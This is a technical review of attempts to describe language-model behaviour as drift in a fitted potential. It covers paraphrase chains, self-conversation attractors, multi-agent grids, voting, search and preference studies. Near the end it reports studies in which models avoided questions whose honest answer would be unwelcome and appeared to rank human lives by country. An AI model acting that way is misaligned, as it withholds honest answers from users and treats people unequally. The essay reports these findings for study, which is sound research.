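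Geng and colleagues tested whether transition probabilities from the first half of a run could predict the second half. They kept the sentences that a chain had visited at least five times, about ten per chain, and merged all the others into one state. One prediction uses Kac's formula, which gives the average number of steps between visits to a state as 1/π, where π is the state's long-run share of visits. A sentence with a 5% share should return every 20 steps on average. The predicted gaps correlated with the observed ones at 0.53 to 0.73 on a logarithmic scale, so the single-step probabilities helped predict behavior over longer stretches.

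They were worse at predicting how often each sentence would appear. The error here is the share of visits that would have to move to another sentence for the prediction to match the data.

| Starting sentences | Error of the fitted stationary distribution | Error of reusing first-half frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Film scripts | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Books | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| News | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Assuming that the second half would look like the first worked better for all three sources. Geng and colleagues conclude that the chains had not reached a stationary state. But the fitted chains would have reached one quickly, because the starting state's influence shrinks by about 30% to 40% per step and is almost gone after 20. The merged state is a likely reason for the mismatch. It doesn't distinguish a sentence the chain has just reached for the first time from one it left hundreds of steps ago, so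 the fitted chain can't represent a slow drift in wording.

These results mean that −ln of a sentence's frequency in such a run is a poor estimate of its potential, because the frequencies in the next few hundred steps could be quite different even if V were fixed. The results do not show that detailed balance fails, since Geng and colleagues did not compare steps with their reverses.

### When the model remembers

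So far, the prompt at each step has contained only the latest text. When Wang and colleagues instead gave a model its last two paraphrases and asked for a third that differed from both, the cycle of two became a cycle of three.

This happens because the instruction requires the model to follow A and B with a different text, C. After B and C, the model can return to A, a wording it already favours. The state is now a pair of texts, and the chain goes from (A, B) to (B, C) to (C, A) and back to (A, B). The pair (B, C) can't lead straight back to (A, B), because the next pair has to start with C. As with the sliding window of tokens, most steps have no reverse, so no finite potential fits.

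Pooling runs could conceal this. If half of the runs repeatedly went from A to B to C and back to A, and the other half went the opposite way, there would be as many steps in each direction between every two texts. A table of single steps would then pass the loop test, although each run went round in only one direction. Researchers therefore need to keep the order of the texts within each run when a model can see its history.

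### Models in conversation

A conversation carries far more history than two paraphrases, because each new message is generated from the whole transcript so far. The best-known example of where this can lead is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes tests of the two models. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them minimal instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom.

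In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then expressed profuse gratitude, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or near silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, every transcript contained the word "consciousness", on average 96 times. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had been given a specific task or role.

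An attractor here is a region that conversations reach from many starting points and then tend to stay in. It need not be a minimum of a potential, because a chain that settles into a one-way cycle of three answers also has an attractor but has no potential. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to count how often conversations leave the region as well as how often they enter it, and the system card reports only the drift in one direction.

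The end state also depends on how long the conversation lasts. When the copies could stop at any point, they did so after about seven turns, usually with thanks and before any spiritual themes appeared. The short chains that passed through TURKEY likewise ended before the long-run pattern developed.

In the latest test of this attractor, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026, *Worldviews in Large Language Models*) had seven models from several companies talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages, five times each. Four of them (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) reached spiritual or symbolic language within the first half and did not leave it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not reach it. The end state is therefore not unique to Anthropic's models, and not all of Anthropic's models reach it consistently.

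This study comes closest to recording transitions, because another model assigned each stretch of 14 messages to one of six ordered phases. But it reports the phases over time, not the rate of moving between them in each direction. Even if none of the 20 conversations by the four models ever left the final phases, the probability of leaving during one stretch could still be as high as 7%. Each conversation had about 30 messages left after reaching those phases, or two separate stretches of 14, so there were about 40 chances to leave across all 20 conversations.

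Even exact transition rates might not show whether a potential exists. If conversations only move between neighbouring phases, the phases form a line, and some potential will fit any set of rates along a line. A test would need states that form loops, such as topics that a conversation can move through in different orders.

There is also direct evidence that the state includes more than the latest message. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed a finished conversation before a set of survey questions, the models described the world as better, safer and more alive than they had when given the same questions without it. A phase label or a final message leaves out most of that earlier text. One way to measure the text's effect would be to give a model the same late message with and without the earlier conversation and compare the continuations. Starting conversations in spiritual language would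 also show how often they return to ordinary subjects.

### When two different models talk

Ko and Geiping (*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, 2026) studied 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, and tracked how the numbers changed. Copies of the same model began in a similar region and moved towards an end region characteristic of that model. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places, and the models still separated when the researchers removed the opposing roles.

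One of their measures overstates the evidence for this separation. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final messages and the nearest other model's by the spread of the model's own messages. This ratio can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups always includes the spread of each, and two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2. Ko and Geiping note that every model scores above 1, with values from 1.50 to 4.08, but a score above 1 doesn't by itself show separation. The repeated runs are better evidence for recurring end regions.

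When different models debated, each moved towards the other's region, but not equally. Claude Haiku changed little and strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A deeper potential for Claude Haiku could explain this, but so could a difference in speed.

Suppose two models choose between a plain and an ornate style, and each sees only the last message. The first model changes from plain to ornate with probability 0.3 and back with probability 0.1. For the second, those probabilities are 0.01 and 0.03. Run alone, the first is ornate 75% of the time and the second 25%, so the potential difference between the two styles has the same size in both models but the opposite sign. If they take turns, about 71% of the messages are ornate. This is close to the first model's 75% because the second model usually keeps the style it receives.

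The end state of a mixed conversation therefore depends on how readily each model moves, which a potential doesn't describe. As in the other conversation studies, Ko and Geiping measured paths and end points, not the probability of each step and its reverse.

### A grid of agents

Larger groups have too many possible states to count individually, such as 2⁴⁰⁰ for 400 agents that each output yes or no. Statistical physics offers a way to avoid counting them if each agent responds to its neighbours by a simple rule.

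De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of a model on a square grid. At each step, the program picked an agent at random, told it the answers of its four nearest neighbours and asked which answer it would like to have. The study used three small open-weight models and about a billion model calls. It fitted their responses with

ln[odds of yes] = 2(h + Jk),

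where k is the number of neighbours saying yes minus the number saying no. The bias h measures the agent's own preference for yes, and the coupling J measures how strongly it follows its neighbours.

If this formula is exact, the whole grid satisfies detailed balance. Write s = 1 for yes and s = −1 for no. The potential is then

V = −J Σ s_i s_j − h Σ s_i,

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs and the second over agents. When one agent changes from no to yes, V falls by 2(h + Jk), which is the logarithm of the odds. Two numbers would therefore be enough to give the relative probability of any two configurations in the long run. This is the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets.

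For all three models, the bias was much larger than the coupling. The coupling was strongest for Llama 3.1 8B at its lowest temperature, where the bias h was about 2.8 and the coupling J about 0.35. Even then, the formula gives an agent a 94% chance of saying yes when all four neighbours say no. Phi-4-mini had almost no coupling at any temperature. The agents agreed mostly because they were copies with the same preference, and De Nobili warns against treating such agreement as the result of deliberation.

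Detailed balance is also less surprising when coupling is weak. If agents ignore one another, each is a separate two-state chain, and a group of such chains always has a potential. Detailed balance can therefore fail only when agents influence each other.

In a group of agents that influence one another, detailed balance requires the influence to be equal in both directions. Suppose every agent gives weight a to the neighbour on its right and weight b to the neighbour on its left, perhaps because of their order in the prompt. Two adjacent agents both start by saying no. The left one changes to yes, then the right one does, then the left one changes back, and then the right one does. The loop sum for these four steps is 4(b − a), which is zero only when the weights are equal. With weights of 0.1 and 0.3, the cycle is 2.2 times as likely in one direction as in the other.

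Detailed balance also restricts how agents respond to their neighbours. If agents look only at the number of neighbours saying yes, each additional yes must raise the log odds by the same amount. An agent that simply follows the majority breaks this rule, because the yes that creates a majority changes its answer and any further yes has no effect. The fitted formula uses a straight line, so it assumes part of what a test of detailed balance would have to establish.

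De Nobili doubts that detailed balance holds on the grid and gives one indirect sign against it. As the grids grew, those with an odd number of agents per side behaved differently from those with an even number, most clearly for Llama. Persistent one-way flows could cause this, but the grids were at most 35 agents wide, and small grids can behave irregularly for other reasons.

The study leaves for future work a direct test of whether the measured transition rates fit any energy function. Much of the data for it may already exist. If the logs record which neighbour gave which answer, fitting a separate weight to each position would show whether influence is mutual, and comparing the log odds for zero to four yes answers would show whether they change linearly with the number of yes answers.

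## What can a fitted potential predict or help to control?

Song and colleagues suggest using a potential to measure how strongly an agent's answers drift, to strengthen or weaken that drift by voting, to match it to the task, and to detect overfitted models. They support only the first two uses with calculations.

### The action as a measure of directionality

The minimum action is small when a model's common transitions nearly all go downhill, so Song and colleagues use it to measure how directional the model is. They approximate it as 1/(σ√π), where σ is the spread of the fitted potentials, on a scale where a flat potential gives 1. If the potentials follow a bell curve, this expression is the probability density, near zero, of the gap v in potential between two random states. They weight each gap by e^(−v), so only small gaps matter when the curve is wide, and these weights add up to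 1. Doubling the spread should therefore halve the action.

| Agent | σ | Predicted action | Measured action |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaSearchFitter, formulas | 4.38 | 0.129 | 0.150 |
| GPT-5 Nano, words | 2.30 | 0.245 | 0.195 |

The derivation seems to have lost a factor of ½. Under detailed balance, if downhill steps are equally likely whatever the gap, a pair with a gap of v contributes to the action in proportion to e^(−v/2). Averaging this weight over the bell curve gives 0.24 for the formulas and 0.39 for the words, well above the measured values. One-way transitions may explain part of the difference, since the fit pushes their states apart, which shrinks the action. A wider spread still goes with a smaller action, but the close numerical match in the table is probably partly luck.

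The action also misses any direction that a potential cannot represent. Fitting V lowers the action of the reversible chain with states A, B and C from 0.85 to 0.81, but it doesn't lower the action of the circulating chain. Entropy production, which Sagawa estimated for GPT-2, ranks these chains in the opposite order, because it is zero for the reversible one. A high action can therefore mean either that a model has no consistent direction or that it moves in cycles.

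Song and colleagues recommend the action partly because it can be estimated from a limited sample of transitions. But small samples bias the estimate downwards, because if a step appears once and its reverse never does, the fit treats the step as a descent, even if both are equally likely. A comparison between two agents needs similar numbers of states and prompts, the same rules for handling failures, and a baseline from randomised transitions.

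### Voting as a temperature control

Suppose a program asks the model for M answers at each turn and moves to a new answer only if at least n of them agree, where n is more than half of M. Otherwise it stays where it is. If the model gives answer g with probability T, the vote for g passes with probability

T′ = Σ (M choose k) T^k (1 − T)^(M−k), summed from k = n to M.

When T is small, the first term dominates and T′ is roughly (M choose n) T^n. The binomial coefficient cancels in the ratio of a step's probability to that of its reverse, so voting raises the ratio to the power n and multiplies V by n. Song and colleagues compare this to lowering the temperature of a physical system, which makes the system favour low-energy states more strongly.

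In each row of the table, the forward step is five times as likely as its reverse before voting. The program requires six votes out of ten, so the approximation predicts a ratio of 5⁶ = 15,625 after voting.

| Forward probability | Reverse probability | Forward vote passes | Ratio after voting | V difference multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.8 times in a million | 13,600 | 5.9 |
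| 0.50 | 0.10 | 38% of the time | 2,570 | 4.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 99.8% of the time | 272 | 3.5 |

The approximation is good in the first row, but the program would need about 3.6 million model calls for each successful forward step. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) likewise notes, in the context of training models for majority votes, that an answer with a small probability has an exponentially small chance of winning. Raising M while keeping n fixed makes success more likely, but n must stay above half of M so that only one answer can win. Voting is practical when one answer is already common, but the multiplier is then smaller and varies from pair to pair.

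Because the multiplier varies, voting can break detailed balance. Suppose A leads to B with probability 0.9 and to C with 0.1, B leads to A with 0.6 and to C with 0.2, and C leads to B with 0.6 and to A with 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities around the loop gives 0.036 in both directions, so the chain has a potential. After six-out-of-ten voting, the product from A to C to B and back to A is 1.45 times the product in the other direction, so detailed balance no longer holds.

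The rule V′ ≈ nV also assumes that a failed vote uses up a turn. If the program repeats the vote until it passes, each state's potential shifts by minus the logarithm of its chance of passing. For example, if the two states in the second row are the only answers that ever win, each state always leads to the other, so their potentials become equal.

Many systems instead choose the answer with the most votes, even without a majority. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that K independent votes select the model's most frequent answer with probability at least 1 − (a − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2), where a is the number of possible answers and γ is the difference in probability between the most frequent answer and the runner-up. With three answers and a difference of 0.2, 200 votes select it at least 96% of the time. With enough votes, each state has only one successor, and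 multiplying V by a constant no longer describes the chain.

Stronger agreement does not make an answer more accurate. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win.

### Exploring and refining

Song and colleagues suggest a low action for tasks that resemble a model's training data, such as healthcare, and a high action for research at the frontier of mathematics or physics. They also suggest changing the action during a search for formulas. The model's drift is likely to help while the current formulas fit badly, but it may lead away from better ones once they fit well, because a low potential means only that the model tends to move towards a formula, not that the formula fits the data. The advice is plausible, but they leave testing it to future work.

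A model can have a high action without exploring widely. Suppose a model always alternates between two answers. The two answers have equal potentials, so the action is as high as a flat potential allows, but the model never reaches a third answer.

The evidence on whether exploration helps is mixed. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on eight tasks, including route planning, packing and equation discovery. In each of 30 rounds, a program showed the model some of the best solutions so far and collected ten new ones. The novelty of a model's solutions did not predict its final result. The best predictor was how often a model beat the best solution found so far. Models that often improved on the solutions in their prompts also tended to get better results. Novelty helped only when the solutions in a round stayed close together.

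Zhang and colleagues also replaced some of a good refiner's proposals with those of a weaker one. Results worsened sharply in route planning and packing. This supports the idea that refinement contributes to good results, although the two models may have differed in other ways. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) makes a better case for exploration. The language models it tested searched greedily and covered less of the space than CMA-ES, a conventional optimiser. They did well on functions with many local minima, where almost any descent reaches an acceptable solution, but CMA-ES beat them on physical tasks whose best solutions were isolated. The right amount of exploration therefore seems to depend on how good solutions are distributed, and V does not describe that distribution. Neither study measured the action.

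A system can run several searches at different settings instead of choosing one. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) combines "hot" searches, which use tolerant selection and prompts for unusual ideas, with "cold" searches, which use strict selection and prompts for refinement. Promising candidates pass from hot to cold. The designers set these temperatures themselves and do not need a fitted potential.

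### Overfitting

An overfitted model has learned details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Song and colleagues conjecture that such a model may follow many local strategies instead of one overall potential, so departures from detailed balance could reveal overfitting. They do not report a test of this conjecture.

How well a potential fits may not show whether a model has learned a general rule or memorised its responses. A model that names the next day of the week has learned something correct and general, but its outputs circulate strongly, so a potential fits them poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of answering ATTITUDE looks more like a memorised response, yet a potential fits its transitions perfectly because they contain no loops.

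To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune a model for longer and longer on a small dataset, measuring at each stage the loop sums and the gap between its performance on training examples and on new ones. They would need to sample the same loops precisely each time, because overfitting may make answers more repetitive. Researchers would then observe rare steps less often, which would change the apparent fit even if the true loop sums stayed the same.

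### Frequencies and hitting times

For many purposes, simpler measurements work as well as a fitted potential. To find which answers a model will produce most often, one can count them in a long run, or calculate the stationary distribution π from the transition probabilities if the run has not settled. Neither method requires detailed balance.

A fitted potential can predict the probability of a reverse step from that of the forward step. If the model goes from f to g with probability 0.2 and the potential is 5.3 nats lower at g, the reverse probability should be about 0.001. Measuring a probability that small directly would take thousands of prompts. The prediction is only as reliable as the evidence for detailed balance, which is weakest for rare steps.

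For reaching a particular goal, the more useful number is the hitting time, which is the expected number of steps to get there. Suppose Y connects only to X, X also connects to the goal Z, and each of these steps has a probability of 0.4 in either direction. If the program can go back to the previous state after an unhelpful step, the goal is 2.5 steps from X on average and 5 from Y. V doesn't show this difference, because all three states have the same potential.

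Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) prove in *Caterpillar of Thoughts* that hitting times are enough to guide such a search optimally. The program keeps one state, draws successors from it, and moves on only when a successor has a shorter expected time to the goal. They tested a variant with GPT-4 on 100 puzzles where the task is to write an expression equal to 24 using four given numbers. It solved 81%, against 74% for Tree of Thoughts, an established method, and used 15,300 tokens per puzzle instead of 19,200. The true hitting times were not available, so the variant used GPT-4's own estimates of how promising each partial solution was. It also had two runs at each puzzle.

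Predicting whether an agent will finish its task does not require a potential either. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain with two final states, success and failure, and calculates the chance of success within a given number of steps. In seven controlled simulations, it fitted the chain to half the runs and predicted the other half with an error of at most 0.053. A finite potential could not describe such a chain, because the chain never leaves its final states. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) also uses states that a process cannot leave. It follows groups of 40 agents and counts how many incorrect hypotheses survive each round and how many new ones they produce.

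### Steering a search

No one appears to have used a fitted potential to steer a search agent or to compare one agent with another. In the closest work, *SMCEvolve* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a system that searches for computer programs using a reward that the researchers define. The system always accepts a proposed program with a higher reward, and accepts a worse one with probability e^(−β × the loss of reward). As β rises during the search, the system becomes less likely to accept worse programs.

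Compared with three similar systems, SMCEvolve made fewer model calls and had the best score on 29 of 34 tasks in mathematics, code speed and equation discovery. In a circle-packing task, it scored 0.9993 when the influence of reward on the choice of starting programs grew over time, 0.9760 when it always started from the best program, and 0.9514 when reward had no influence. Each score is the best of three runs on one task, so the results only suggest that increasing the influence of reward over time helps.

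Detailed balance matters here because of a shortcut in the acceptance rule. The exact rule also includes the ratio

p₀(g) T(f←g) / [p₀(f) T(g←f)],

where f is the current program, g is the proposed one, and p₀ is the probability that the model writes a program without seeing another. Commercial models do not reveal these probabilities, so Jiang, Zhu and Zhu set the ratio to 1. This is exactly right if the model's proposals satisfy detailed balance with p₀ as the stationary distribution. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), which evolves training tasks for a model, also accepts proposals on the basis of reward alone. It warns that even when every edit can be undone, the proposals need not be reversible in this sense.

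A fitted V could show how the shortcut affects a search. If the proposals satisfy detailed balance with some potential V and the reward is R, a search with a fixed β settles into a distribution proportional to e^(βR − V). It therefore favours programs that the model tends towards, as well as those with high rewards. Adding V(g) − V(f) to the exponent in the acceptance rule, where f is the current program and g is the proposal, would remove the model's influence on the final distribution. A proposal with the same reward as the current program but a potential 2 nats lower would then be accepted 14% of the time.

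This correction would be hard to apply in SMCEvolve because many of its prompts include other programs found during the search, so the transition probabilities keep changing. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* would be a better place to try it, since its prompts contain only the current task. In both systems, most proposals are new, and a potential fitted to past transitions is undefined for states that have never appeared. The search would need a way to calculate V from the features of a program or task.

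## What do one-way tendencies show about a model's preferences?

Under one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE far more often than it went back. A preference for ATTITUDE, meaning a disposition to choose it over PERSONAL when both are available, could produce this pattern. Several other causes could too, so the counts alone don't show that the model prefers ATTITUDE.

One possible explanation for a low potential is familiarity: the model may have been likely to give that answer before it was shown any examples. ATTITUDE is an especially familiar answer. A popular motivational puzzle uses the same letter values to show that HARD WORK adds up to 98, KNOWLEDGE to 96 and ATTITUDE to 100, and it probably appears many times in language models' training data.

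Some answers are also easier to produce than others. Suppose a word is so hard to spell or add up that nine in ten attempts at it fail. If failures count as turns, every step into that word becomes a tenth as likely, and its potential rises by ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Failures after a word also affect its potential, and account for 4.05 nats of the 4.74-nat difference between PERSONAL and ATTITUDE.

The wording of a prompt can strongly affect which option a model chooses. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose option B 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under the other. A potential measured with one prompt could change just as much if the prompt were reworded.

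Sampling settings also change V. For one-token answers, halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the reversible chain with states A, B and C, this increases the gap in V between B and A from 0.51 to 1.22 nats, although the model is the same.

Finally, the experimental procedure can create a tendency. In Cui and Yu's coin-flip experiment, GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads because the model avoided predicting zero heads. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, tended to avoid predicting all heads. The models differ in which of these two dead ends they avoid, and that difference could be mistaken for opposite tastes.

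### A hub with no preference behind it

An answer can look favoured because it is similar to more of the other answers, even if the model has no preference among them. Suppose the model is given a sofa bed, a sofa or a bed as an example, and always answers with another of the three that is similar to it. A sofa bed is similar to both a sofa and a bed, but a sofa and a bed are not similar to each other. The model therefore always answers "sofa bed" when given a sofa or a bed, but when given a sofa bed it answers "sofa" half the time and "bed" the other half.

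From A, the model goes to B or C with probability ½ each. From B or C, it always goes to A. The chain therefore spends half its time at A and a quarter at each of the others, so π = (½, ¼, ¼). The step from B to A is twice as likely as its reverse, so A's potential is ln 2 (0.69 nats) lower than B's. If A had 100 neighbours instead of two, the gap would be ln 100 (4.6 nats), about the size of the gap between PERSONAL and ATTITUDE.

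The gap doesn't change if B and C become more attractive. They are still equally attractive, so a model at A moves to each half of the time, and a model at B or C can still only move to A. A direct choice between A and B would reveal the difference. The table assumes that the model chooses each option in proportion to its attractiveness.

| Attractiveness of B and C, relative to A | V(B) − V(A) | Chance of choosing B over A |
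|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.69 | 25% |
| Equal | 0.69 | 50% |
| Three times | 0.69 | 75% |

In the last row, the chain drifts towards the less preferred answer. The cancellation is complete only because B and C have no other neighbours and are equally attractive. In a network with more connections, attractiveness also affects V.

### What makes a formula's potential low?

Unlike the word game, the search for formulas has an outside measure of how good an answer is, which is how well the formula fits the measurements. Song and colleagues give the potentials of five formulas, where x is the input variable and each p is a parameter the program adjusts to fit the data.

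| Formula | Parameters | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ tanh(p₂x + p₃) + p₄ | 4 | 5.70 |
| p₁ − p₂/(x + p₃) | 3 | 0.88 |
| p₁x / [1 + p₂ ln(x + 1)] | 2 | −0.57 |
| p₁ tanh(p₂x) + p₃ | 3 | −1.57 |
| p₂ + p₁(1 − e^(−x)) | 2 | −3.30 |

The two tanh formulas show that V does not measure how well a formula can fit. Adding a constant inside the tanh turns the formula at −1.57 into the one at 5.70, so the longer formula can match any curve the shorter one can, and many others. Yet its potential is 7.27 nats higher, so a step from the longer formula to the shorter one should be about 1,400 times as likely as the reverse. Sparse data may have exaggerated the gap. The program's score also penalises extra parameters, but only slightly if there are many measurements.

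Song and colleagues then looked for an explicit function that calculates the potential from a formula's text. They used IdeaSearch, the system on which IdeaSearchFitter is built, to search for the function that made the action as small as possible, with 16 language models proposing candidates over 4,000 rounds. The best function has 49 parameters and scores features such as a formula's complexity, whether its syntax is valid, which functions it contains and how closely it resembles patterns common in the field.

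They tested this function on the 9,769 transitions with an estimated probability above 5%.

| Change in the calculated potential | Transitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 6,795 | 69.56% |
| Up | 2,523 | 25.83% |
| None | 451 | 4.62% |

Of the transitions that are not level, 73% go down, compared with 50% for a function unrelated to the direction of the transitions. The potential function was tuned on the same database, which could inflate this figure, though 49 parameters are few for so many transitions. The 5% threshold also filters out fewer transitions than it seems to, because every recorded transition from a formula sampled fewer than 20 times passes it.

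The 70% figure also depends on where the steps start. The program picked its starting formulas almost uniformly, so many of them had high potentials. A reversible chain at equilibrium would move up in potential as often as down, even with the same model and the same V.

The function predicts the direction of most steps from the form of the formula alone, without using the measurements. Song and colleagues stress that the models tend to move to formulas with low potentials, even though these may not fit the data better.

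They nevertheless suggest that V may reflect "how far the LLM perceives it to be from the goal". This is possible, because a model can wrongly predict what will fit. From the prompt's description of the data, it might predict that the measurements follow a simple curve that levels off. But simple formulas are also more common in textbooks and easier to write, which would produce the same drift without any estimate of distance from the goal.

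Changing the goal would help separate these explanations. Suppose the measurements rose and fell periodically. If V reflects perceived distance from the goal, formulas with sines should drop in potential and those with exponentials should rise. If V reflects familiarity, the order should stay much the same. Researchers could also ask the models to predict how well each formula will fit and compare the predictions with V.

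The word game counts against this reading as a general account of V. Words whose letters add up to 100 all meet the goal completely, so none is closer to it than another, but their potentials differ by several nats.

### Choosing between two options

A more direct way to measure preferences is to show a model two options and ask which it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models and 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They sampled most prompts ten times, swapped the order of the options and combined the answers. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted

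P(x preferred to y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options were cycles, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

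If all the variances are equal, this formula is almost identical to the Bradley–Terry model, and therefore to the equation for a potential. But a forced choice and a transition ratio come from different kinds of experiment.

In a forced choice, both options are in the same prompt, and their probabilities add up to 1. A transition ratio combines probabilities from two prompts, each containing only one of the states. The model can give any answer to each prompt, except that in the word game it can't keep the word it was given. It therefore never chooses directly between the two states.

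Suppose a model goes from f to g with probability 0.002 and from g to f with probability 0.0005. The potential of g is then 1.39 nats lower than that of f. In a forced choice between f and g, log odds of 1.39 would mean that the model picks g 80% of the time. But here the model gives some other answer more than 99% of the time, and it may have no preference between them.

In the similarity and attractiveness account, the log odds of choosing g over f would depend only on the two answers' attractiveness. The log ratio of the transitions also includes ln Z(g) − ln Z(f), where Z is the total weight of the answers available from a state. If the answers in the hub example are equally attractive, the log odds are zero, but the log ratio is ln 2 in favour of A, only because A has two neighbours.

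### How consistent are the choices?

Forced choices also have problems. One is that the order of the options can determine the answer. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) asked models to choose among four arbitrary labels (ZK, MP, RV and QT). In all 50 of its answers, Grok 3 picked whichever label was listed first. A model's choices can evidently be perfectly consistent even when the options give it no reason to prefer one over another.

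Mazeika and colleagues found similar habits in their data and interpret them as a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" whether $3,000 or a car came first, but it chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000 and the car in both when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns a fixed habit into a 50–50 split. This made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices, which supports their interpretation, at least for GPT-4o.

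A forced choice can also turn a slight lean into what looks like a strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They assumed that utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, a ln N + b, where b depends on the country. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. With a = 0.2 and both variances equal to 1, a rate of ten to one requires a difference of only 0.46, which corresponds to a 63–37 split between equal numbers of lives. (These values are for illustration.)

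*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country disappeared when the model could give a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their stated preferences and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", which they did between 48.2% and 100% of the time. "Depends" may mean that the question leaves out something important, so not all of these answers necessarily show indifference. But they show that forced choices can create rankings that models would not otherwise express.

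Other studies have tested whether a single utility function can describe a model's choices, which is close to asking whether transitions have a potential. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare jokes, possible victims in a moral dilemma, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In the moral dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Across the models and tasks, such inconsistencies were too large to be noise around one ranking, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed.

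Their test assumes that the utilities of all items are equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues allow some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. A utility model of that kind can fail the test, but it can't produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several internally consistent rankings. Suppose it uses each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability two thirds. The log odds around the loop add up to 3 ln 2, or 2.08, so no single utility function fits. Switching between potentials can make transitions circulate in the same way.

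The fitted number of rankings in the moral dilemma ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.9 is less certain because, in simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Models then chose between each version and 30 other statements. A consistent model should never choose a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one.

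| Model | Consistent sequences, reasoning off | Consistent sequences, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is strict because one small dip among the seven versions makes a sequence fail, but a model that chooses every version equally often passes. Reasoning helped all three models, though the largest was not the most consistent. Ajayi and colleagues argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices and harder to predict new ones. Likewise, it is easy to fit a potential to a fixed set of transitions and harder to predict new transitions.

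Numerical judgements fail a similar check. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models what a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be indifferent between keeping the first and swapping it for the second plus $10. The models' answers departed from this rule, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can accurately summarise the answers. The models were judging a person's preferences, though, and may be more consistent about their own.

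### Do the choices affect behaviour?

Picking "A" may have no consequences for a model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. Their fit included a separate term for the position of each option, so that a habit of picking the first would not count as a preference. The models tended to avoid longer versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more than longer versions of creative ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

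One result connects these choices to the word game. The researchers let models write about anything, then made up questions that would lead to similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every category of real questions from Quora. The gap between a model's most and least preferred categories was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale used in chess, or about 3.5 nats.

The models chose to write what they already tended to write. This could be a preference, but familiarity or ease could also drive both the free writing and the choices. Agreement between V and forced choices therefore would not show that V measures a preference. Style may also have contributed, since a language model wrote these questions, people wrote the others, and the models generally preferred well-written questions.

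A model's preferences may have little influence on how well it does a task, even when its choices are consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model won, and judges compared the entries without seeing this promise.

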